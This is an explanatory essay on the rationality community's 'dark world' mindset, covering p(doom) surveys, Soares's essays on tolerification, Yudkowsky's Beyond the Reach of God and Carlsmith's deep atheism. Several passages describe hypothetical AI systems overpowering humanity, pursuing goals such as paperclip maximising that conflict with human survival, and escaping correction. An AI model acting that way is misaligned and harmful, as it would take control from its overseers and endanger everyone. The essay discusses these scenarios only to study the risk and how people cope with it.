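# The "dark world" mindset in the rationality community and the emotional weight of taking existential risk seriously

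## The rationality community and what it means by a dark world

People with the "dark world" mindset try to face the possibility that humanity's future will go terribly without talking themselves out of it, and then to base their actions on what they see. The mindset is found mainly in the rationality community, which the EA Forum's *Rationality community* entry describes as a social and intellectual community interested in Bayesian epistemology (roughly, how to revise beliefs as evidence comes in), cognitive bias and existential risk. The community centres on the website LessWrong, and its main influences are the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the blogger Scott Alexander.

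Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 as a home for a long series of essays on how people reason badly and how they might do better. He was also among the first to argue at length that an artificial intelligence much smarter than humans would, by default, pursue goals that leave no room for them. In 2000 he co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It spent most of its history on the mathematics of keeping such a system under control, and now mostly argues in public that nobody should build one. Nate Soares, a former Google engineer, began running MIRI in 2015 and is now its president. He and Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title fairly summarises its thesis. Soares told reporters for Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he does think human extinction is the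 most likely outcome, though people often don't believe him when he says so.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A disaster that humanity could recover from does not count. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, for example, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies will have slid into authoritarianism by 2040. That would be a disaster by any ordinary standard, but it would be existential only if it were permanent.

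The community's shorthand for the size of the risk is p(doom), a person's stated probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. According to L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, a programmer in Boston seems to have used the term first, in 2009, and Yudkowsky later made it popular. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The deadline also varies (ten years, the end of the century, ever), and people often don't mention one.

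"Timelines" are estimates of when AI will reach some level of capability, and they too depend heavily on the exact question. AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the answer was 2061. For automating every *occupation*, however, the latest answer was 2098, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so wide. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the much narrower question of when an AI will succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was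 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting competitions, expected it in 2028.

### How far the estimates differ

People who work on AI risk give high estimates of it, though the estimates vary more than outsiders tend to assume. Axios gives 99.99% for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) identifies Evan Hubinger as head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic. Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He and Soares are both alarmed, but they disagree about whether humanity is more likely than not to survive, at least over the next ten years.

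The best recent snapshot of a whole group's views comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small invitation-only meeting for leaders in the field. In February 2026, 59 attendees gave their probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, not only AI. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people answered 70% or higher. As several critics quickly pointed out, people who think the risk is negligible don't get invited to a summit on it, while MIRI's circle, which tends to be gloomier, is only one of several camps that such a meeting would have to draw on. Respondents' comments are perhaps more useful than the averages. One respondent put extinction below 10% but still saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, so the same person could honestly report a low or a high p(doom), depending on the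 definition.

Estimates vary more widely outside these circles. Axios reports about 20% for Elon Musk, 10% to 25% for Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. Yann LeCun, another founder of the field, thinks any figure is a wild guess but that the catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

The AI Impacts survey is the main source for the views of researchers at large. On average, its respondents put the chance that future AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 18.3%. The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, including some who said 100%. He concludes that outsiders can usually rely on an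 expert consensus, but that there isn't one here. That seems right, and the sample gives further reason for caution. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 1,580 usable respondents. People at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. The answers also predate the advances in AI capabilities since the end of 2024.

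*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) put a slightly modified version of the same question to people attending a talk on the subject. Their mean answer before the talk was 50.5%. The paper suggests that self-selection may explain the difference from the earlier result, along with differences in wording and two more years of AI progress.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many people highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. This is some evidence that the disagreement depends on who has read about AI safety, but it is weaker than it appears. People mostly study AI safety because they are already worried, so we would expect reading and worry to be correlated whether or not the arguments they read are good.

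A more basic complaint is that none of these figures measures anything. Shendruk argues that a number like 10% lends scientific authority to a claim with no data behind it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and compared unfalsifiable ones to religious argument. Hinton, who has given a number himself, says that anyone who offers one is reporting a gut feeling. These objections are a good reason not to care about the difference between 15% and 20%, but they don't show that the risk is small, since a confident estimate of 0.1% would lack data too. They also weaken the dark-world mindset less than one might think, because it only needs the risk to be serious and nothing to rule it out. One of Hanania's readers made a similar point about policy, saying that a 2% and a 17% chance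 of extinction call for much the same response.

### Where the phrase comes from

Soares, who posts on LessWrong as So8res, opened his series on guilt with an essay called *Replacing guilt* (So8res, 2015). He wrote that many people are motivated by guilt and shame. Some binge on television and then work hard the next day out of remorse, and others feel guilty whenever they stop working before they are exhausted. He wanted to replace guilt and shame with a drive that doesn't depend on self-punishment. The collected edition, *Replacing Guilt* (So8res, 2022), has five main parts after a short preliminary one. The fourth, "The dark world", contains ten posts with titles such as "Being unable to despair", "Detach the grim-o-meter" and "Come to your terms".

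By that point in the sequence, Soares had told his readers to drop their sense of obligation and forgive themselves for being mortal, and three people had told him that he had broken their motivation. He owed them a replacement. He proposed that looking directly at how bad the world is can give people resolve.

In "See the dark world", the second of the ten posts, Soares describes the dark world as one in which a human life is worth almost anything and yet a few thousand dollars is enough to save one. People who notice the tension between these facts tend to reject one of them. They insist that nobody may put a price on a life, or they decide that lives can't be worth so much after all. Soares calls this "tolerification", the reflex of finding reasons why a bad state of affairs is acceptable.

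His other examples are a job applicant who failed the interview because he lacked the skill, people dying in extreme poverty, animals that evolved to eat other conscious animals, a beggar whom passers-by pretend not to see, and the 150,000 people who die every day. None of these is about AI, even though Soares was running an institute devoted to the dangers of AI when he wrote them. Applying the idea to AI is a natural extension of what he wrote.

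The community also doesn't use "the dark world" as a fixed label. Many people on LessWrong who lie awake over AI have never used it, and those who do may mean something else by it. One commenter, who worked with disabled and autistic people and felt drawn to effective altruism (a neighbouring movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good), asked how he could waste time on leisure once he had "seen the dark world". He meant the suffering of strangers, and he felt it as an accusation, which is close to the opposite of what Soares intended.

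### Three separate commitments

The community has no settled term for this mindset, so this report uses "dark-world stance" for three commitments that people usually hold together. The first is the belief that the future may go terribly and that nothing guarantees otherwise. The second is not to explain this possibility away. The third is to act on that view rather than on a more comfortable one.

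A person can easily accept some of these without the others. A chemistry teacher who has followed the AI debate for years might put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She doesn't avoid thinking about the number, and she will defend it in conversation. But she goes on teaching as before because, as far as she can tell, she has no skill that the problem needs, she has two children at home, and she suspects that people who reorganise their lives around a forecast tend to decide badly. She holds the belief and arguably keeps the rule about attention, but she rejects the rule about action.

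It's hard to see how she is being inconsistent. An argument that she is would need a further premise, such as that her effort would make a difference or that she owes it. Soares doesn't supply the second premise, since he spent an earlier part of the series telling people to drop their obligations. He even allows that a reader who looks squarely at the dark world might decide to stop trying so hard and move to a cabin in the woods. He reports that looking makes him determined. Whether it does the same for other people is an empirical question, and much of the case for the stance depends on the answer.

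Across the United States, believing in the danger without acting on it may well be normal. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults from October 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the same survey, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Ticking "somewhat likely" takes no effort, so one shouldn't read too much into the 53%. Still, if even half of those people meant it, tens of millions of Americans hold the first commitment and have changed very little about how they live. Wanting somebody else to act is also easy. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems,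 which is evidence of their politics but not of much about what they do in their own work.

People can practise the second commitment without the first. Soares's favourite exercise is to ask "what if?" questions, such as what you would do if you weren't good enough for your job. You can think carefully about the answer without yet believing the premise.

People who accept all three commitments can still disagree about what to do. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither it nor his earlier employer, OpenAI, was acting responsibly. Hubinger, who publicly backed his view of the danger, still worked at Anthropic when newspapers quoted him. Both men could say they were acting on a clear view of the risk, because the third commitment rules out little more than acting on a more optimistic view than one believes.

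### What the stance is not

A pessimist expects things to turn out badly, whereas someone who holds the dark-world stance believes only that they may, and that nothing will step in to prevent it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% can hold the stance in full, and someone who puts it at 90% but is indifferent does not hold it. Soares devotes the last of the ten posts to a related confusion. Friends of his had despaired at the dark world and then gone from "this is hopeless" to "nothing matters". He thinks this is backwards, because an empty universe would give nobody cause for despair, so anyone who feels it must already think something is worth saving.

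Soares suspects that cynics, who believe they see clearly, are often doing the reverse. Someone who decides that people are callous by nature comes to expect callousness, which makes it easier to bear. On this reading, cynicism breaks the rule about attention by making the bad thing feel normal. Soares himself thinks that almost everything is broken even though almost nobody is evil.

Duncan Sabien, another prominent LessWrong writer, uses similar imagery for a different subject in his essay "Truth or Dare" (2025). He had posted a list of about forty prompts for the party game. Some readers found them refreshing and asked when they could play. Others saw demands for humiliation, and one could not think of anyone, even a spouse of many years, with whom any of the prompts would be comfortable. Sabien takes the split as a sign that people live in different social worlds. Some find other people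 mostly kind and trustworthy, while others find the world cold and full of manipulators, and each group can point to a lifetime of good evidence. He also thinks surprisingly few people are in between.

His light and dark worlds concern whether the people near you are safe to be around, while Soares's dark world concerns whether the universe is acceptable as it stands. These questions have little to do with each other. A person can trust all her friends and neighbors and still think it quite likely that they will all be dead in twenty years.

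## The premise that nothing guarantees a good outcome

In *Beyond the Reach of God* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that many people fail to apply the first commitment of the dark-world stance, even though it can sound too obvious to need an argument. Hardly anyone will say that human extinction is impossible, but he says many people, including his younger self, reason as if it were.

In *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes a piece that Yudkowsky wrote at seventeen. Yudkowsky wrote that he was fed up with dictatorships, disease, world hunger and mortality itself, and he was sure that people could end all of it. In those years he also assumed that a mind far smarter than ours would figure out what was right and then do it, so it made sense to build one soon. He later decided that this was a mistake and traced it to a feeling, vaguer than a belief, that everything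 would somehow be all right in the end. He devised the thought experiment in the essay to get rid of that feeling.

Yudkowsky's argument starts with the God he believed in as a child in an Orthodox Jewish family. That God didn't grant every request, just as good parents don't do everything for their children. But good parents don't let a toddler walk under a car, and the young Yudkowsky took it for granted that God would also step in if a horror was bad enough. He could imagine arguing only over how bad it had to be.

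Yudkowsky next considers a universe inside a computer, using the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a cell with three living neighbours is alive, a cell with two stays as it was, and all other cells are dead. These rules can carry out any computation that a computer can, so Yudkowsky thinks a large enough grid could contain conscious beings. If somebody ran such a grid and its inhabitants suffered horribly, God could intervene by flipping the computer's transistors. But suppose nobody runs it, and you only ask what *would* follow from a given starting pattern. The answer is a mathematical fact, like seven being odd, so God can't change it.

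In that world, a counterpart of Genghis Khan might murder a million people and live more happily than most. His victims might be innocent and might pray, but whether anyone rescues them depends only on which cells are alive and which are dead. Yudkowsky's point is that nobody would prevent the murders, and he suggests that our own world is similar.

Written out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

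1. In a universe that runs only on fixed rules, the rules and the starting state settle everything that happens.
2. The rules contain no exception for outcomes that are unjust or horrible.
3. So, in such a universe, the fact that an outcome would be horrible does nothing to stop it.
4. Our universe runs only on physical law, with nobody standing by to correct the result.
5. So the fact that human extinction would be horrible does nothing to stop it.

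Yudkowsky sometimes puts the conclusion more strongly and writes as if absolutely anything could happen, which is literally false because physics rules out a great many things. Cause and effect can also protect people. As one of the essay's first readers pointed out, Hitler had to build tanks before he could use them, which gave his enemies time to prepare. The numbered version is consistent with all this. Its only claim is that an outcome's badness doesn't itself prevent it. Any real protection has to be something in the world, like an immune system or an army, and can therefore fail.

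Many religious people will reject the fourth premise, and the thought experiment gives them no reason to accept it. But belief in God doesn't settle the matter by itself, because a believer already has to accept that God allowed the Holocaust. She needs some further reason, such as a promise in scripture, to think that he would prevent human extinction.

Yudkowsky writes mainly for atheists, who accept the fourth premise but, he thinks, often haven't followed it through. They may trust in democracy, technology or human progress, and feel that it couldn't lead to anything really bad, at least not without some compensation. One reader wrote that they had thought all this was old news, but then noticed that deep down they assumed the universe couldn't be *that* unfair. They expected daily life to make them forget the insight before long.

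Yudkowsky's main historical example is less convincing. Some people think the Second World War would have happened in much the same way if Hitler had become an architect, and Yudkowsky suspects that they can't accept that so many deaths could depend on such a small accident. A reader objected that John Maynard Keynes had warned as early as 1919 that the Treaty of Versailles was preparing the next war, when he had surely never heard of Hitler. Yudkowsky answered that he meant only that the century would have gone very differently. Whoever is right, people can reach a conclusion like this from evidence as well as from wishful thinking, and the conclusion alone doesn't show which.

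### From possible to probable

None of this makes catastrophe likely. Physics allows all the air in a kitchen to collect in one corner, but this is so improbable that people can safely ignore it. Physics also allows a wonderful future. Yudkowsky distinguishes possibility from probability, writing that someone who can't picture even one lawful universe in which the dreadful thing happens isn't "ready to argue probabilities". The thought experiment is meant to come before an argument about probabilities and can't replace one.

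One reader argued that if there is any chance of annihilation, however small, it will eventually happen. This is true if the risk stays constant. If humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction every century, it has about a 35% chance of lasting ten centuries, and that chance falls towards zero over longer periods. Others replied that the risk may shrink. If it starts at 10% and halves every century, the chance of surviving *forever* is about 81%. In general, if the risks in successive centuries are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the chance of surviving them all is the product (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…, which stays above zero as long as no single risk is 100% and the risks add up to a finite total. Long-term survival therefore depends heavily on whether people can keep reducing the risk. Yudkowsky ends his essay with much the same hope, that humanity might put up some guardrails and lay down some padding.

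The case for expecting a catastrophe from AI requires evidence for at least three claims: that somebody will build systems that could overpower humanity, that those systems will have aims that conflict with human survival, and that people will fail to correct the problem in time. The relevant evidence is about how fast capabilities grow, how trained systems behave in situations their training didn't cover, and how well companies and governments respond to warnings. Someone who gives each claim a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, would put the chance of all three at about 73%, while someone who gives each 20% would put it below 1%. Both can accept every step of Yudkowsky's argument, which helps explain why people who share his premise estimate the risk so differently.

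### Deep atheism

Carlsmith thinks that a more general attitude lies behind all this, and he calls it deep atheism. A shallow atheist just doesn't believe in an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God. A deep atheist also withholds basic trust from whatever might take God's place, such as nature, parents, teachers, scientific institutions or the rationality community itself. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky as saying that his parents' religion broke his trust in the sanity of the people around him, and that nobody starts growing as a rationalist until this trust breaks. (Whether such experiences explain a person's fear of doom is a separate question from whether the fear is justified.)

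Carlsmith borrows two words from Chinese thought to describe what the attitude does to people. He uses "yin" for receiving and letting go and "yang" for acting and controlling, and leaves aside most of their traditional meaning. People can be very yin if a good God runs the world, because they can rely on something trustworthy, but if nobody runs it, somebody has to keep watch and take charge, which is yang. When forming beliefs, however, the deep atheist tries to be wholly yin, taking in the evidence without favoring the conclusion they would like.

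Distrust of nature turns into fear of AI through the premise that nothing guarantees a good outcome. If a good God made everything, then whatever exists must be good somehow, even if we can't see how. Without God, there is no longer any reason to expect this. Carlsmith compares the situation to shaking a box of sand. If a good world is like a sandcastle, a shake almost certainly won't produce one, and the most likely result is just sand, which is neither good nor evil. He adds that this depends on what you value. Yudkowsky wants a sandcastle, but someone who thinks a world is good so long as nobody suffers in it should be quite happy with a box of sand.

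Yudkowsky doesn't think intelligence would make up for this. He thinks it helps a mind get what it wants but doesn't supply the wants, so an AI that wanted only paperclips would use its intelligence to make more paperclips. When he was young, he believed something like the opposite, that a smart enough AI could do moral philosophy and discover what it ought to want. Some philosophers disagree with his current view. If there are moral facts that any good reasoner can detect, AIs should come to agree with us about morality once they are smart enough, just as we would expect them to agree with us about mathematics. Carlsmith doubts this, though he is less sure than some deep atheists are. Even if it were true, it might not help much. People often agree that they should give to charity and then don't, and an AI might likewise know what is good without caring about it.

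Carlsmith explains in *An even deeper atheism* that the same distrust can extend to human beings. Yudkowsky holds that value is fragile, so a powerful AI whose goals leave out just one thing people care about, such as not being bored, might fill the future with a single ideal experience, repeated forever. The usual explanation is that two sets of goals can agree in everyday cases but diverge when someone pursues them to the extreme. That ought to be true of people's goals too. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, may agree about most practical questions with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. But with unlimited power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second might prefer to leave it empty. Taken far enough, this reasoning leaves you with nobody to trust with the future except yourself, and perhaps not even yourself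 next year, since you might have changed your mind by then.

Carlsmith says this isn't Yudkowsky's view. He doesn't hold it himself either, since he thinks plenty of humans would do far better with that kind of power than an AI that maximizes paperclips. But then part of the reasoning must be wrong. Either small differences in values do less damage than the theory implies, which would also be good news about AI, or human values converge when people think about them for long enough. Carlsmith regards convergence as a convenient assumption that still needs a defence, and even if it's true of humans, it might not be true of machines.

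Carlsmith's other reservations are mostly about vigilance. Keeping watch takes time and energy, and whether it's worthwhile depends on how likely the danger is and how much effort the precautions require, not on the mere possibility of danger. He finds the constant alertness of Yudkowsky's fictional heroes tiring even to read about. A careful person might look at the evidence, find her parents sane and her institutions competent, and conclude that she isn't in much danger, in which case she should relax. If a parent says that something is safe, it's usually worth checking only if the child expects to judge better than the parent. Carlsmith also notes that one way to have nobody above you is to regard everybody else as beneath you. He finds Yudkowsky much more persuasive on death than on the competence of other people.

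The box of sand analogy also proves little once there is evidence. Most arrangements of atoms aren't cars, but that gives a woman looking at her car no reason to doubt that it is one. AI companies train minds, largely on human writing, and try to correct what they dislike, rather than picking minds at random. This doesn't show that the result will be good, but it makes the odds for shaken sand a poor guide to it.

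Gloomy expectations can also mislead people. Yudkowsky often criticises biologists who expected animals to evolve restraint in breeding for the good of the group. He cites an experiment in which Michael Wade selected beetles for small population size, and reports that they evolved to eat eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Carlsmith looked up the averages and found that these beetles had eaten fewer eggs and larvae than the control group. He found nothing about females. A reader then found in the rest of Wade's paper that the populations varied widely, and that some of the small ones were more cannibalistic than the controls. Yudkowsky was therefore partly right, but the results were more mixed than his bleak account suggested.

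In *Notes on deep atheism*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2025) describes a rival attitude he calls optimistic cosmism. He agrees that the universe as a whole looks indifferent, but he is impressed that it allows creatures as small as us to understand it and to build places where life is good. Several billion people now get enough to eat, learn to read and live past seventy. Nothing in physics guaranteed this, and we can easily imagine universes in which it would be impossible.

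Optimistic cosmism is compatible with Yudkowsky's premise, since a universe that permits safe places needn't keep them safe. Nielsen recognises this and says the prospect of artificial superintelligence has tested his optimism. He worries about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, which is roughly the idea that many civilisations will come across a technology that destroys them. If it's true, the abilities that let people build good places also lead them to their own destruction, and a bad outcome is much closer to probable than the premise alone implies. Humanity's survival so far is only weak evidence against the hypothesis because, as Nielsen notes in another context, people can only ask such questions in a universe that has been friendly enough to them up to now.

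### Love without trust

In *Loving a world you don't trust*, the last essay in the same series, Carlsmith accepts deep atheism's claim that nobody may assume in advance that reality is good. He also broadly shares its distrust of nature and of intelligence on its own, although he would rather decide case by case how far to trust a particular thing. But he points out that trusting something means counting on it to turn out well, which leaves most of your attitude towards it open. For example, you can love your five-year-old son without trusting him to manage your money.

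Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still feel very differently about the world. Carlsmith contrasts the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, who shuddered at an indifferent cosmos, with the astronomer Carl Sagan, who felt wonder at it, and he sides with Sagan. He takes from G. K. Chesterton the idea that one can be loyal to the world as one is to a family or a country, so that its misery becomes a reason to stay and fight for it. He finds this loyalty in Prior Walter, the hero of Tony Kushner's play *Angels in America*, who has AIDS. Prior's symptoms vanish when he reaches heaven, but he returns to earth and his illness because earth is his home and he wants more life.

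This position is attractive, and it doesn't assume that seeing the world honestly means not loving it. But loving the world doesn't make it safer. Timothy Treadwell, whose story Carlsmith tells early in the series, loved the grizzly bears he lived among, and one of them killed and ate him. Carlsmith would presumably love the bears too, but carry bear spray. He also thinks loyalty has limits, since nobody should love hell as it is. He reminds deep atheists that they are part of the reality they are judging. How good that reality turns out to be depends partly on what people choose, so a bad outcome isn't guaranteed either.

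### Whether people should believe it

One reviewer returned to Carlsmith's first essay after two years and remembered the term "deep atheism" but almost none of the details. The reviewer doubted that argument could settle whether deep atheism is correct, because the attitude depends on people's values and their general sense of what reality is like, and nobody can fully spell these out. The reviewer treated whether people should believe in it as a separate question, advised ordinary people against adopting it as a creed, and didn't expect good consequences if they did.

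The first doubt seems right about deep atheism as a whole, but the premise of this section is much narrower. It is only that no protector stands behind the laws of physics. Another reader argued that trust and distrust are feelings we have about people, so anyone who distrusts nature is still treating it as a person. That is a fair criticism of the name, and perhaps of the mood, but it doesn't count against the premise either. Yudkowsky's own word for nature was "neutrality", and no step in his argument requires anyone to feel betrayed.

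In *Beyond the Reach of God*, Yudkowsky tells readers who care most about being happy not to spend much time on the idea that nothing guarantees a good outcome. He suggests they wear a seat belt, get health insurance, perhaps sign up for cryonics (freezing the body after death in the hope of later revival), give some money to reduce existential risk, and stop there. He thinks only people who mean to take on a problem where a single mistake could be fatal have to think about it. He and the reviewer may mostly agree about what ordinary people should do.

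Several readers accepted the essay's conclusion and asked what good despair would do. One compared despair to a baby's crying, which works because adults come. If there are no adults, the reader argued, crying about the universe is no use, and we might as well go straight to asking how we can improve it.

Yudkowsky could agree with nearly all of this. He included some hopeful remarks in the essay to avoid causing needless despair, and he told his commenters that he meant to fix the universe, or at least pad the nearest part of it. But he could dispute how easily people can act on the fact that nothing protects them without first going through the unpleasant part. People can accept this fact in words and still neglect a safeguard, because part of them feels that nothing so terrible could really happen. For them, the unpleasant part may be the moment when the fact sinks in, and it's hard to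 see how they could act on it without that moment. Yudkowsky doesn't promise that understanding the danger will be enough, and a twelfth-century peasant who understood her position perfectly would still have had no way to escape death.

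## Tolerification: explaining a bad situation until it seems acceptable

Yudkowsky's readers could agree that nothing protects them and then keep acting as if something did. In "See the dark world", Soares tries to catch people doing this. His first examples of tolerification are two invented people and a fox.

Carol has convinced herself that she doesn't need to worry about suffering far away. She is kind, works to improve her own town and gives to her church, and she reasons that nobody could expect more of her. Dave failed a job interview, and when he tells his friends about it, he dwells on how biased the interviewers were and how stupid their questions were. In Aesop's fable, a hungry fox can't jump high enough to reach some grapes and leaves remarking that they were sour anyway.

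None of them thinks the world is good. Carol would say it's terrible that children suffer abroad, but only after satisfying herself that she has done her duty to them. The fox would rather believe in a world with worse grapes than in one with ripe grapes he can't have. People who tolerify may still readily say that the world is broken and that their political enemies broke it. But according to Soares, they rarely accept a bad fact without some explanation that takes the pressure off them.

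Carol is an awkward example because Soares had already told his readers to drop their sense of obligation. If nobody has a duty to help strangers, then Carol is right that she owes them nothing more. Soares would presumably answer that her mistake is to think that what she owes settles whether the suffering is acceptable. Someone with no duty to help needs no excuse, and can still want the children to live.

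### The price of a life and its value

Soares's other example is an argument between Alice and Bob, who first appear in his allegory *The value of a life*. In a village of people who never age, everyone would do almost anything to save a neighbour. Then a dragon arrives and demands a yearly tax in gold that rises with each person's age. It eats whoever can't pay. The villagers dig for gold with their bare hands and neglect their food and shelter, and the dragon eats ten of them. The next year they push themselves even harder, and it eats fifty. After that they start looking after themselves and making tools. The dragon eats a hundred of them in the third year, before the tools have begun to help, but only two in the fourth.

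Many years later the village has become a civilisation where saving one more life costs about as much as a thousand cinema tickets. Its people make films only because the boost to morale saves more lives than spending the same money in the mines would. Alice concludes that a life is worth a thousand viewings of a blockbuster. Bob is appalled and says nobody can put a price on a life.

Soares thinks each is half right. Alice is right about the price, because if you have $1 million and can save people for $5,000 each, spending it all on one person means letting 199 others die. Bob is right about the value, because without the dragon the villagers would give up far more than a thousand trips to the cinema to save a friend. The price depends on how many other people need the same money, and it doesn't measure how much a life matters.

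Soares compares the few thousand dollars it takes to prevent an early death today with a future in which people might tear apart a thousand suns to prevent one. He treats the gap as a measure of how bad things are now. Alice and Bob each deny one side of this comparison, and both feel better afterwards. Alice has less to worry about, and Bob doesn't have to work out where his money would save the most people.

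Bob deserves a better defence than Soares gives him. Soares describes a button that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a random person, and he says you should press it for $10 and spend the money on saving lives. If saving a life costs $5,000, $10 saves 0.002 lives on average, which is 2,000 times the 0.000001 lives lost on average by pressing the button. Many people would still refuse, because they think it's wrong to risk killing someone who hasn't agreed to it, even to save others. Soares replies that people drive, even though a year of driving carries perhaps a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing somebody. That is a good answer to anyone who says that no such risk is ever acceptable. But a woman who has thought about all this and still won't press the button isn't necessarily avoiding the facts. She may know that more people will die because she refused, and think that's terrible.

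Alice becomes a cynic and gets her relief by lowering the standard, without having to believe anything cheerful. Someone who says that all charities are corrupt has a gloomier view of the world than Carol, and at least as good an excuse for not donating. Soares says only that he *often* reads cynicism this way, which is sensible, since some charities are corrupt and an auditor who finds one isn't doing so for comfort.

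### The "what if" exercise

When Soares notices his attention moving away from a bad fact, he asks what he would do if both of the claims he wants to choose between were true. What if an unwanted pregnancy can ruin two lives *and* the unborn have a right to life? This example is well chosen because each side of the abortion debate is tempted to deny one half of it. What if people are dying of poverty, and you need a new car to keep your job, but you could spare the money if you really had to? Soares doesn't answer these questions or claim that any of the descriptions is accurate.

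Dave could ask himself what he would do if he had failed because he wasn't good enough. He might practise more or change careers. If he needs a job immediately, he might apply everywhere, knowing that he is underqualified but that more applications improve his chances. If he blames his interviewers, he could still do any of these things, but he is less likely to think of them, and he has to work up some indignation after every rejection.

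Soares finds that having a plan for a bad world makes it easier to admit that you live in it. He refers readers to an earlier version of the idea, Yudkowsky's *Leave a Line of Retreat* (2008), named after Sun Tzu's advice to leave a surrounded enemy a way out. Yudkowsky had met a woman at a rationalists' gathering who believed in souls and saw no point in cryonics, because she thought the soul wouldn't stay with a frozen body. He suggested that she picture a world without souls, and what she would do in it, before asking whether she lived in one. She might find that she could simply sign up for cryonics. Similarly, someone who can't bear to think about losing her job will be bad at estimating the chance of layoffs, so she should first work out how long her savings would last and who else is hiring.

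Yudkowsky wants the exercise to produce a fair estimate, and he stresses that picturing a frightening idea doesn't mean you secretly believe it. Some ideas scare him even though he thinks they are false. Soares wants the exercise to motivate people, so he tells readers to stay in the bad world for a while and let the desire to change it grow. His version is probably worse for accuracy. After an hour of vividly imagining a disaster, people may think it more likely simply because it comes to mind easily.

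### Trying it on AI

A hypothetical accountant with a four-year-old daughter has begun to read about AI risk. She would rather not believe both that AI has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone within twenty years and that she can do almost nothing about it. On most days she dismisses the risk, telling herself that clever people must be dealing with it or that somebody is always predicting the end of the world. On bad days she accepts the risk but decides that extinction wouldn't matter much, since everyone would die together and nobody would be left to mourn.

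So she asks what she would do if both were true. She would keep paying into her pension, because in four cases out of five she will probably need it. She would stop putting off the long trip with her daughter. She might give a few hundred pounds a year to a group working on the problem and write to her MP, without expecting much from either. She wouldn't quit her job. These are modest choices, and she could make most of them if the risk were 5%. She now knows roughly how she would live in the bad case, so she can read the arguments over whether the risk is 20% or 0.2% without needing them to reach a particular conclusion.

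People can have a line of retreat from job losses, but not from human extinction. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that for Muslims in some countries, picturing life as an atheist means picturing being put to death for apostasy. For everybody, picturing extinction likewise means picturing their own death. The accountant can still plan for the years beforehand.

In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), Ruby, another LessWrong writer, is much stricter about refusing to explain a bad situation away. Ruby won't take comfort in still having a chance, or in plans that don't make much sense, and doubts that someone who believes in doom but never thinks about it is any better off than someone who doesn't believe in it. Sarah recommends nearly the opposite in *a defence of slowness at the end of the world*. She thinks people who work on AI risk should work in what she calls the Fast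 World, where everything may change within a few years, but shouldn't live there. She defends what she calls denial, such as wanting to believe in decades of happy marriage when a friend gets engaged, because that is part of being happy for a friend.

Sarah may not be tolerifying. She stops thinking about a catastrophe in the evening and thinks about it again at work, but she doesn't argue that it would be acceptable or find reasons why it won't happen. Soares's main practical complaint is that people who tolerify stop seeing what they need to do. This hardly applies to Sarah, who still sees it during working hours.

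### The argument and its weak points

Soares doesn't set his argument out formally, but it comes to roughly this:

1. The facts are already as they are, whether or not anybody admits them.
2. People can survive facing them.
3. Explaining them away hides useful actions.
4. Facing them produces resolve.
5. So people who want to make things better should face them.

Only the first premise is close to a point of logic. It also opens the Litany of Gendlin, which people on LessWrong repeat to themselves when they suspect something unpleasant: "What is true is already so. Owning up to it doesn't make it worse." The words come from *Focusing*, a book by the philosopher and psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin, and weren't originally a poem, according to the wiki page *Talk:Litany of Gendlin*. Admitting that a tumour is malignant doesn't make it grow, though some facts do depend on what people believe.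 A bank, for example, can fail because its customers think it will.

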